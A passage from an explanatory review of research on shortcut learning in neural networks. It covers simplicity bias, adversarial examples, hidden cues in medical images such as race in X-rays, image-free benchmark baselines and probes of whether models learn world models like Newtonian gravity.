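| 4,000,000 | 1,002,000 | 210,000 | 60,000 |

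The robust model takes 8,000 more bits to describe than the spurious one but encodes each example in 0.2 fewer bits, so its total description becomes shorter after 8,000/0.2 = 40,000 examples. The Bayes-optimal model takes another 50,000 bits to describe and uses 0.05 fewer bits per example than the robust model, so its total description becomes the shortest after 50,000/0.05 = 1,000,000 examples. In the *robustness window* between these two points, the model with the shortest total description is also the one that will still work when the environment changes.

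More data helps up to the window and hurts beyond it. But the window doesn't always exist. If the robust model took 50,000 bits instead of 10,000, no amount of data from that mixture would make it the shortest. The spurious model would remain the shortest until 232,000 examples, and then the Bayes-optimal model would replace it.

Marty and colleagues suggest ways to reach the window sooner. More varied training environments make the simple cue less predictive, so a model that relies on it needs more bits to encode the data. Pretraining on other data may already have taught a network much of what the robust model needs. If that shortened the robust model's description from 10,000 bits to 4,000, the first switch would come at 10,000 examples instead of 40,000.

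### Coloured digits with watermarks

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. They coloured the digits red or green. In one environment, red went with the label for high digits and green with the label for low ones, and in the other the colours were reversed.

In the first experiment, three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour alone predicted the label 75% of the time. The digit's shape predicted it perfectly but was harder to learn. According to the theory, a network should rely on colour when it has few examples and on shape when it has many.

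The second experiment used equal numbers of images from both environments, so colour alone was useless. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, which limited a network using only shape to 85% accuracy. They added a watermark to the last column of pixels, using one of 50 random patterns for each environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment and combine it with the colour to work out every label, including the flipped ones. Under the theory, networks should rely on shape for a while and then abandon it for the watermarks.

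To measure how many bits each model takes to describe, the researchers trained networks on data in which only one kind of feature was informative. They then measured the regret of prequential coding, which is the number of extra bits used before a network has learned the pattern. From these measurements, they predicted the number of examples at which the shortest description would change. Separately, they trained ordinary networks on different amounts of the full data. To see which features each network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell.

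Across many versions of the task, with different amounts of noise and numbers of watermarks, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. In both experiments, the networks switched from one feature to another gradually, whereas the idealised learner switches all at once.

The agreement is somewhat less surprising than it looks, because the researchers measured a feature's simplicity by how quickly the same kind of network learns it. The result shows that researchers can forecast which of two features a network will use when both are present from how fast it learns each one alone and how well each one predicts the label. It does not show that networks prefer features that are simple in some absolute sense. The networks had only two hidden layers, because measuring learning speed requires training from scratch many times. The theory also treats features as separate,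 while real features overlap and each predict only part of the label.

A shortcut can therefore be simpler than the robust solution, like the colours in the first experiment, or more complex, like the watermarks in the second. The pneumonia networks could have used both kinds. The hospital was easy to detect, but a network with far more data might also learn patterns specific to each ward and X-ray machine. A model can rely on a shortcut whether its description is short or long.

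### The dispute over simplicity bias

Researchers disagree about whether networks' preference for simple patterns, called *simplicity bias*, is mainly a strength or a weakness. Many rules fit any set of training examples, so a learner needs some such preference, called an *inductive bias*, to extrapolate.

The favourable case starts from networks that nobody has trained. Setting the weights at random makes a network compute some function f, and some functions turn up far more often than others. Work in this line, including *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), uses an upper limit of the form

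P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where P(f) is the probability of getting f, K(f) is an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. Complex functions are therefore individually rare. The limit has a rigorous proof only for the true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when it is large enough.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) treats this preference as the prior in a Bayesian analysis. If real data are also structured and simple, the match would help explain why networks do well on new examples even though they can memorise noise. As evidence, Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a set fitted the training data. The resulting networks did about as well on new data as networks trained normally. That would mean the preference comes largely from the network's design, because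 weights that fit and generalise take up much more of the space of possible weights than weights that fit but don't generalise.

*Solomonoff induction* (2026) questions what this explains, because any predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length and so can be said to prefer simplicity in some sense. The useful claim is that the particular things that are simple by a network's measure are common in the world, which is a claim about the world as much as about networks.

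*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) brought the unfavourable case to prominence. The researchers stacked pairs of pictures so that a handwritten 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to separate the two classes perfectly, but relied only on the digit. Swapping the vehicles at random did not affect their accuracy, while swapping the digits reduced it to chance. The networks could have used the vehicles, since one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles to learn from.

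A learner seeking the shortest description would do the same, because once the digit predicts the label perfectly, using the vehicle as well saves no bits. In another of their experiments, the preference for simplicity did harm without any shift in the data between training and testing. The artificial data had one simple feature that was right 95% of the time and several complex ones that were always right. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100% accuracy on new examples. With the simple feature added, they relied on it exclusively and reached only about 95%. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had also fitted some noise. Neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately altered inputs fixed the problem in these datasets.

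These were artificial tasks, built so that one feature was clearly simpler than the rest. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier evidence relied on such data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They proposed a definition and established the bias for networks with a single hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports harm even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut. A network's preference for simplicity can widen the difference in accuracy between two groups of examples if one group is more complex to the network than the other.

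The two sides are mostly considering different tests. Mingard and colleagues explain success on new data from the same source, where the main danger is fitting noise, and a preference for simple functions guards against that. Shah and colleagues are mainly concerned with what happens when conditions change. The watermark experiment complicates their case, because the preference for simple functions kept the networks relying on the robust feature for longer before they learned the shortcut.

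Preferring the shorter description probably favors the wrong pneumonia classifier. The hospital classifier needs only one easily learned cue, while the imagined second classifier needs several hundred faint ones. With few X-rays, the hospital classifier is likely to have the shorter description and the better guarantee, even though it will fail in Indiana.

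## Features that several models find and people cannot see

Suppose two teams train pneumonia classifiers separately, and both networks rely on the same faint pattern, which no radiologist can see. The agreement is evidence that the pattern is genuine only if the networks would have been less likely to agree on a spurious one.

Much of the research on this question concerns *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets them wrong. In a well-known case, a network that had recognised a panda labelled the altered picture a gibbon. An image altered to fool one network often gets the same wrong label from others with different weights and training data. Some researchers took such mistakes as a sign that networks fit noise, but if each network had fitted noise of its own, the shared mistakes would be hard to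 explain.

### The relabelling experiment

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the alterations change patterns that really predict the label. Let y be the label, either +1 or −1, and let f(x) be the value of a feature for image x. The feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. A *non-robust feature* is useful on ordinary images, but this average falls below zero if someone makes the most damaging small change to each image. For example, if the average is 0.1 and an invisible change can shift f(x) by 0.3, the average can drop to −0.2, so the feature points to the wrong class on average.

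To test whether such features are enough to classify photographs, Ilyas and colleagues took these steps:

1. They trained a network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.
2. They picked a wrong class for each training photograph and altered the photograph imperceptibly until the network assigned it to that class.
3. They changed the label to match, so a picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "frog".
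4. They trained a new network on these altered pictures alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The second network would have learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs if the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first. The experiment used CIFAR-10, where random guessing is right 10% of the time, and a simplified version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

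| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, wrong class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, same wrong class for every picture of a kind | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the stricter test. When the wrong class is random, altering a dog towards "cat" may also make it slightly more cat-like in visible ways, and a network could learn from thousands of these small changes. When every dog is relabelled "frog", a network that learned from visible shapes would call ordinary dogs frogs. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discussion and Author Responses* that a small alteration cannot reverse a visible feature, so the new network must have learned from something else.

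Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that this is a case of *distillation*, in which one network is trained to reproduce what another has learned. The first network had learned from correct labels, and the altered pictures contained some of what it had learned. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the first network could only have passed on features that work on ordinary photographs, which was their point. Still, the second network did not discover those features independently.

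Separately trained networks provide better evidence of independent discovery. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the strictly relabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also the ones most often fooled, after ordinary training, by pictures altered for the first network. This suggests that the networks had independently learned similar non-robust features.

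These features predict labels in new images from the same source, so they are not noise, but they may still be shortcuts. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on five sets of medical images. Networks that had only non-robust features to learn from reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue types, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%.

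Mouton and colleagues also trained networks to resist small alterations, which discourages them from using non-robust features. On tissue images, this lowered accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08%. But when the test images were blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded, these networks scored 45.78% and ordinary ones 24.89%. The same reversal occurred in most of the other datasets, though not for pneumonia. The images were small and the damage was artificial, so the results may not hold for images from a different hospital.

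### Mistakes that belong to one network

Some adversarial examples are just errors. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes alterations designed to push one network towards a wrong class while keeping ten others, trained from different random starting points, on the right one. These alterations fooled the first network 98.6% of the time, but a freshly trained network made the same mistake only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for alterations made in the usual way.

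Nakkiran repeated the strict relabelling experiment. A new network trained on images with the usual alterations classified 23.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, but one trained on images with his alterations classified only 2.5% correctly, because it had learned to match visible shapes to the wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that such errors exist, and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also took the result as further evidence that alterations fool other networks when they change features the networks share.

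Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, turned this idea into a measurement. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and measured how far an alteration to an image moved the copies' average prediction. They divided this by the typical distance between predictions for ordinary images of the two classes. A result near 0 means the alteration exploits a quirk of one network, and a result near 1 means it moves the copies' predictions about as far as a real change of class would.

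When each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, 64.3% of the successful alterations scored below 0.1, compared with 0.2% when the limit was 8/255. The quirks were also fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, the network returned to the correct answer for 85.7% of images whose alterations did not fool the copies, while images with ordinary alterations kept their false label 95.1% of the time.

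Comparing retrained copies of a network can expose a mistake that depends on one copy's random starting point, but not one that comes from the training data, because all the copies share that data. If one training X-ray has a scratch, every copy may memorise the scratch.

A rival theory is that adversarial examples come from the way networks store ordinary features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis observe that networks can represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call *superposition*. The features then overlap, so changing some affects the readings for others. If 100 features each overlap with "ear" by 0.05, increasing each by 0.1 raises the reading for "ear" by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, even though no ear has appeared.

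In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made networks easier to fool, and that training them to resist alterations reduced superposition. In a standard image network, they could test only the second effect, and only with an indirect measure. Their account could also explain the relabelling experiment, because the alterations may encode interfering combinations of features that are useful on ordinary images. The strange patterns in the altered pictures would then be a by-product of familiar features rather than a hidden property of dogs and frogs.

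### Buckner on artefacts

Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, argues that a predictive pattern can be an *artefact*, a systematic pattern that an instrument creates when it interacts with the world, rather than a property of the world or noise. A lens flare in a photograph shows that there was a bright light near the camera's line of sight, but its streaks and discs were not in the scene. Taking more photographs with the same lens would not correct someone who mistook them for objects.

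Scientists can use artefacts once they know what causes them. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, and a naive listener might think the horn itself had changed. Someone who understands this *Doppler effect* can use the shift to calculate speed, as weather forecasters do.

Buckner's closest parallel to neural networks is the *Gibbs phenomenon*. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height for the signal, so it is safe to use for some questions and not others. In a heart recording, it could help separate the phases of a beat, but using it to set a pacemaker's voltage could be a serious mistake.

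Non-robust features could be artefacts of this kind, or they could be real patterns that people lack the senses for. Buckner compares the second possibility to colour contrasts in birds' plumage, which animals with four types of colour receptor see easily but most people cannot see. To tell the two apart, he suggests *triangulation*, which means analysing the same data with very different methods and trusting what they all find. It is hard to know what to vary, because for most non-robust features nobody knows which design choice would matter. The checkerboard patterns in some AI-generated pictures were easier to test, because researchers had traced them to one step in how the networks enlarge images and could change that step.

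### Sex from photographs of the retina

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It scored 0.97 on the scale used for the pneumonia networks, where guessing scores 0.5. Eye specialists knew of no visible difference that would make this possible. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result.

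Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, then predicted sex with a network that software designed automatically. They trained it on 173,819 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. It scored 0.93, and retraining gave the same score. Accuracy was 86.5% on held-out photographs and 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where many patients had eye disease. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that another group's network scored 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans.

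In the Moorfields results, the network identified sex correctly for 85.4% of eyes with no disease at the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina, and for 69.4% of eyes with disease there. This suggests that the network uses the fovea, but does not show what differs there between the sexes. Heatmaps also highlighted the optic nerve and the main blood vessels.

Known anatomical differences account for only part of the performance. Korot and colleagues report that a small study scored 0.78 by combining measurements such as blood vessel angles and artery paths. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) says it is unclear whether networks use those measurements, and set out to find visible sex differences by using the networks themselves. A later paper, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, still describes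 the features responsible as elusive.

There is good evidence of a genuine pattern, because several groups found one using different networks, and Korot and colleagues' network kept most of its accuracy at another institution. The main weaknesses are that both of their collections were British and used cameras from the same manufacturer, and that some people might have appeared in both.

### Race from X-rays

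In the second medical case, researchers searched more thoroughly for explanations. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The researchers treat race as a social category, not a biological one, and radiologists generally believe it cannot be read from an X-ray. The networks scored 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, including X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data.

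Gichoya and colleagues tested possible explanations in two ways. They tried to predict race from a suspected factor alone. If the score was low, the factor wasn't enough. They also removed a factor from the images or held it fixed. If the network still scored high, it didn't need that factor.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | Predict from it alone | 0.55 |
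| Diseases | Predict from diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | Predict from them alone | 0.61 (mammograms: 0.81) |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | Predict from all of them | 0.65 |
| Bone density | Remove the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.95–0.96 for Black patients |
| A marker or one part of the body | Remove any one of nine patches | Little change |
| Hospital or machine | Use only one hospital or one machine | Little change |

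Filtering the images did not isolate the pattern either. The networks still performed well when a filter kept only fine detail and a person could no longer make out any anatomy. When a filter kept only coarse shapes, performance fell seriously only once the images were extremely blurred. The networks did better than chance even on X-rays shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. In most cases, they did almost as well with a single patch, one ninth of the image, as with the whole.

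These tests rule out each listed factor, and the combination the researchers tried, as the main explanation, but they don't rule out factors that nobody measured. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) later found that technical settings for taking and processing the images affect these predictions, so part of what the networks detect may be an artefact in Buckner's sense. An earlier study of 1,296 patients had reached only 0.66, which Gichoya and colleagues suggest may be due to how it adapted a network trained on other data.

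A pattern that predicts race at every hospital can still be a shortcut for diagnosing disease. If a disease is more common among Black patients in the training data, a diagnostic network could use race the way the pneumonia networks used the hospital. Agreement between several diagnostic networks would not reveal the problem, and neither would a doctor looking at the X-rays, since doctors cannot see the pattern.

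### Equal scores, different failures

Networks that score equally well on held-out data may have learned different things. D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained sets of networks that differed only in their random starting points. Their held-out scores were nearly identical, but their scores varied much more on *stress tests*, such as pixelated photographs or retinal images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

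The held-out score doesn't determine which features a network will rely on. If one training run produces a network that works with a new camera and another produces one that doesn't, a hospital can't tell from the score which one it has bought. Disagreement between networks is useful, because when two networks give different answers to the same question, at least one is wrong.

Networks of different designs can also fail on different images for similar reasons. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary image network with one trained to resist small alterations. The ordinary network was more accurate overall, but of 50,000 unaltered photographs, it misclassified 2,140 that the other network classified correctly. Removing fine detail corrected 31.8% of those mistakes, which suggests that non-robust features had misled the ordinary network. Some improvement was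 inevitable, though, because the researchers had selected only photographs that this network got wrong.

When the researchers repeated the comparison with other designs, the affected photographs were mostly different. For any two designs, the number of photographs affected in both, divided by the number affected in at least one, was typically below 0.15. If the two sets are the same size, this means they share about a quarter of their photographs or fewer. Chance alone would give a ratio of about 0.02, so the designs shared some of these failures.

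### What agreement is worth

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues are more optimistic about agreement. They propose that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become larger and more capable, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. To measure this, they checked whether two networks place the same items close together. Better language models, which learn from text, agreed more closely with networks that learn from pictures. But the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they left open whether that is a lot or a little.

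In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks can score as more similar for purely statistical reasons, which explains some of the apparent convergence. After they corrected for this, the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. Networks trained on text and networks trained on images still placed similar sets of items near each other, but not at similar distances.

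Different models can also make the same mistakes. In Nakkiran's experiment, about half the ordinary alterations led a freshly trained network to the same wrong class. Language models make the same mistakes even when no one is trying to fool them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or design had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs were different.

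A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of n models all have the same variance, and every pair has correlation ρ, then averaging the models reduces the variance as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than two.

Shared data are the most obvious cause of shared errors. Any network trained on the pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH can lower its error by recognising the hospital. If ten networks all do this, they provide hardly more evidence than one. The same applies to the tissue-image networks that de Jong and colleagues examined, nearly all of which grouped images by medical centre at least as much as by cancer type.

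Shared design has a similar effect, because networks with the same biases tend to learn the same features from the same data. One such bias is simplicity bias, the tendency to rely on simple features. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, extracted 10,000 features from a standard image network and found that the more complex ones tended to matter less to its decisions. Two networks with this bias may therefore rely on the same simple cue.

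Agreement between models is stronger evidence that a feature is genuine when a shortcut would be unlikely to produce it. Suppose a feature has an even chance of being genuine. A second network trained on the same X-rays might use it 90% of the time if it is genuine and 80% of the time if it is a shortcut, so agreement raises the probability that it is genuine only from 50% to 53%. A network with a different design, trained on another country's X-rays, might still use a genuine feature 90% of the time but a shortcut only 10% of the time. Agreement from that network would raise the probability from 50% to 90%. These rates are invented, but they show why one network trained on separately collected data can provide stronger evidence than many retrained copies.

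## Changing the data and teaching the model small new tasks

Researchers who have only one network can test it by removing part of each input, trying it under new conditions, or training it on a small new task to see how it extrapolates. These tests use only the network's answers, so they work even on a network that nobody can explain.

### Removing part of the input

A *partial-input baseline* is a model that receives too little of each input to do the task properly. If it scores as well as a model that receives the full input, the second model's high score is not evidence that it has learned the task.

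Much of the early work used *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or neither. For example, the premise might be "Animals are running" and the hypothesis "Animals are outdoors". Nobody should be able to answer from the hypothesis alone. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) tested models that saw only the hypothesis on ten datasets, and recommended that future datasets report such a baseline. On SNLI, a widely used dataset, *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) reported 88.28% accuracy with both sentences and 70.10% with only the hypothesis. Guessing would get about a third right. One cause of high hypothesis-only accuracy is that the paid workers who write the sentences tend to use certain words when they need a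 contradiction.

A strong hypothesis-only baseline shows that a model could score well without the premise, but not that a model given both sentences ignores it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested whether models that receive both sentences can override the answer the hypothesis suggests, and concluded that they do not ignore the premise.

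Low accuracy from a model that sees only part of the input doesn't show that a dataset is free of spurious patterns either. Feng and colleagues added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. A with B meant "follows", A with F meant "contradicts", A with D meant "neither", and so on for the other code words. Each code word occurred with all three labels, so a model that received only one sentence learned nothing from it, while a model that received both could get every answer right from the code words alone. Real data contain milder versions of this. When the researchers also gave the hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose to 74.6%, which means it solved 15% of the examples it had previously missed. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", adding the word "camera" changed the model's answer to "contradicts", presumably because children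 in photo captions smile at cameras.

The same problem affects tests of medical images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only language model with three billion parameters on the public questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark. Without receiving any X-rays, it beat every leading image-reading model they compared it with on the held-out questions, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

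Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six benchmarks and tested four leading models from 2025. On average the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy, though some of that comes from lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it there was no image and asked it to guess than when they asked as though the image were attached. A baseline that relies on asking a model to guess can therefore understate how much of its score the model can get without the image. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and Lasik, 2026), models beat chance on medical exam questions when they received only the answer choices, without the image or the question.

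### Swapping the image

A more direct test keeps the question the same and changes the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One system that received only the text scored 55.3%, higher than two of the five that received the X-ray as well. The researchers then replaced each X-ray with another patient's. In one version the correct answer stayed the same, and in the other it was reversed. A perfect system would never change a correct answer in the first version and would always change it in the second.

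| System | Correct answers changed, same-answer X-ray | Correct answers changed, opposite-answer X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral's answers changed about equally often whether or not the correct answer had changed. The other three models used the image, but kept about half of their initially correct answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong.

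The swap test shows whether a system uses the image, but not which part of the image it uses. The pneumonia network that recognised hospitals would do well on it, because an X-ray with the opposite label from the same pooled collection would usually come from the other hospital and so change the network's answer. Choosing the replacement from the same hospital would fix this, but only if somebody already suspected the hospital. Lotfinia and colleagues ran this kind of check on the direction from which the X-rays were taken. In the whole set, the systems that used the image changed their answers 23 to 42 percentage points more often for opposite-answer X-rays than for same-answer ones. When all three X-rays were taken from the same direction, the difference was 16 to 34 points. The second range comes from fewer questions, but it suggests that direction may explain part of the difference in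 the whole set.

### Shifted test sets

A *shifted test set* differs from the training data in a way the tester has chosen. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colours of its walls, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the different paints, and they lost the ability when the experimenters controlled for smell. The new test worked because it separated colour from smell, which had always occurred together. Photographs of cows on a beach similarly separate cows from grass, and networks trained mostly on cows in grass often misclassify these photographs.

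Each shift exposes only the rules that depend on what changed. If researchers varied the sizes of the stars and moons in Geirhos and colleagues' pictures, a network that counted white pixels would fail, but one that relied on position would still pass.

No finite set of shifts can rule out every shortcut. For any model that has passed all the tests, there could be another that gives the same answers on every tested input and different answers elsewhere. The number of conditions to test also grows quickly with the number of properties that can vary. If ten properties of an X-ray, such as the machine and the ward, can each take two values, there are 1,024 combinations. With twenty properties there are more than a million, and that counts only the properties somebody thought of. Feng and colleagues remark that if people could write down every test a model needs to pass, they would already have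 a set of rules that solved the task.

Watching a system for longer does not always help. *Physically Viable World Models* (Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues, 2026) points out that physical systems can look identical but respond differently when someone intervenes. Two boxes may look the same on video although one is ten times heavier, and a model trained on the video cannot learn which is heavier until someone pushes them.

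Shifted tests support a broader conclusion if the tester samples the conditions at random. Suppose a classifier works at all 20 hospitals drawn at random from one country. We can then be 95% confident that it would fail at no more than about 14% of the country's hospitals, because if the failure rate were higher, the chance of 20 successes would be below 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. This conclusion doesn't extend to hospitals in another country or to machines that haven't been built yet.

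### The inductive bias probe

Another kind of test examines how a model learns something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to *foundation models*, which developers first train on a large dataset (*pretraining*) and then adapt to other tasks. One way to adapt them is *fine-tuning*, or further training on a small new dataset. How the fine-tuned model extrapolates from that dataset reveals its inductive bias. A model that has learned how gravity works should extrapolate in terms of masses, distances and speeds.

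The *inductive bias probe* starts with a proposed *world model*, which is a set of states and a function φ that maps each input x to a state φ(x). In the simplest example, a walker moves along a line of five positions. The input is a list of moves ("left", "right" or "stay"), and the state is the walker's final position. From position 1, "right, right, left" and "stay, right" both lead to position 2, so they have the same state.

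For this example, the probe works as follows:

1. Give each of the five positions a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Take 100 lists of moves and label each one according to its final position.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these 100 examples.
4. Record the copy's answers for other lists of moves.
5. Repeat with new random labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.

Let m_D(x) be the answer to input x after fine-tuning on dataset D. The probe produces two scores, averaged over datasets and pairs of inputs:

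R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is high if inputs with the same state get the same answer. D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is high if inputs with different states often get different answers. Both scores are necessary because a model that always answers 1 has a perfect R-IB and the worst possible D-IB, while one that answers at random does well on D-IB and badly on R-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

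They tested five network designs on the walker and on Othello, a game where two players place tiles on an 8 × 8 board. The Othello networks learned from lists of moves, and the state was the resulting board. After pretraining, the networks' top predictions for the next move were always legal for the walker and legal at least 99.2% of the time for Othello. The networks' probe scores were much weaker. Every design in the table except the transformer reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory.

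| Network | Walker R-IB | Walker D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |

The walker scores were higher when the line had fewer positions. Pretraining the transformer on 20 million Othello games left its R-IB about the same and made its D-IB worse.

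The networks tended to confuse states that allow the same next moves. For the walker, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow every move, so a network that only has to predict legal moves does not need to tell them apart. In Othello, the transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different ones. All five designs showed this difference in both tasks. Networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board that still had the right set of legal moves. They had apparently learned a coarser description of the game that was good enough for their training task.

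The scores don't show that pretraining taught the networks nothing about the board. Vafa and colleagues also trained them to identify which player had more tiles. The pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the one without pretraining 75.4%, although the pretrained one's probe scores were no better. The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 examples instead of 100, the transformer's R-IB on Othello was 0.862 and its D-IB was 0.363. With 500 examples, they were 0.578 and 0.853.

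### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues then asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's laws. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in those positions (R² above 0.9999).

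In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine how they will move, so these quantities made up the state. Because the state varies continuously, the researchers compared the network with an *oracle*, a simple model that receives the true state, and checked whether the two treated the same pairs of orbits as similar. They fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of the state. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

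They also taught it to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true force vectors in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They applied *symbolic regression*, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions. Each sample gave a different formula. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance, and another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

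Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it had a separate law for each sample. The formulas are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because symbolic regression always returns some formula. Five odd ones could also mean that the network's force predictions followed no simple law. Either way, the network had not learned to predict forces from the state. Simulating only pairs of bodies with similar masses did not help.

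### Kepler's orbits and Newton's forces

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses in the early 17th century, decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a force. A network could predict orbits either by fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it, or by calculating the current force and using it to predict the planet's next small movement. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the details of training determine which method a transformer learns. They made three changes.

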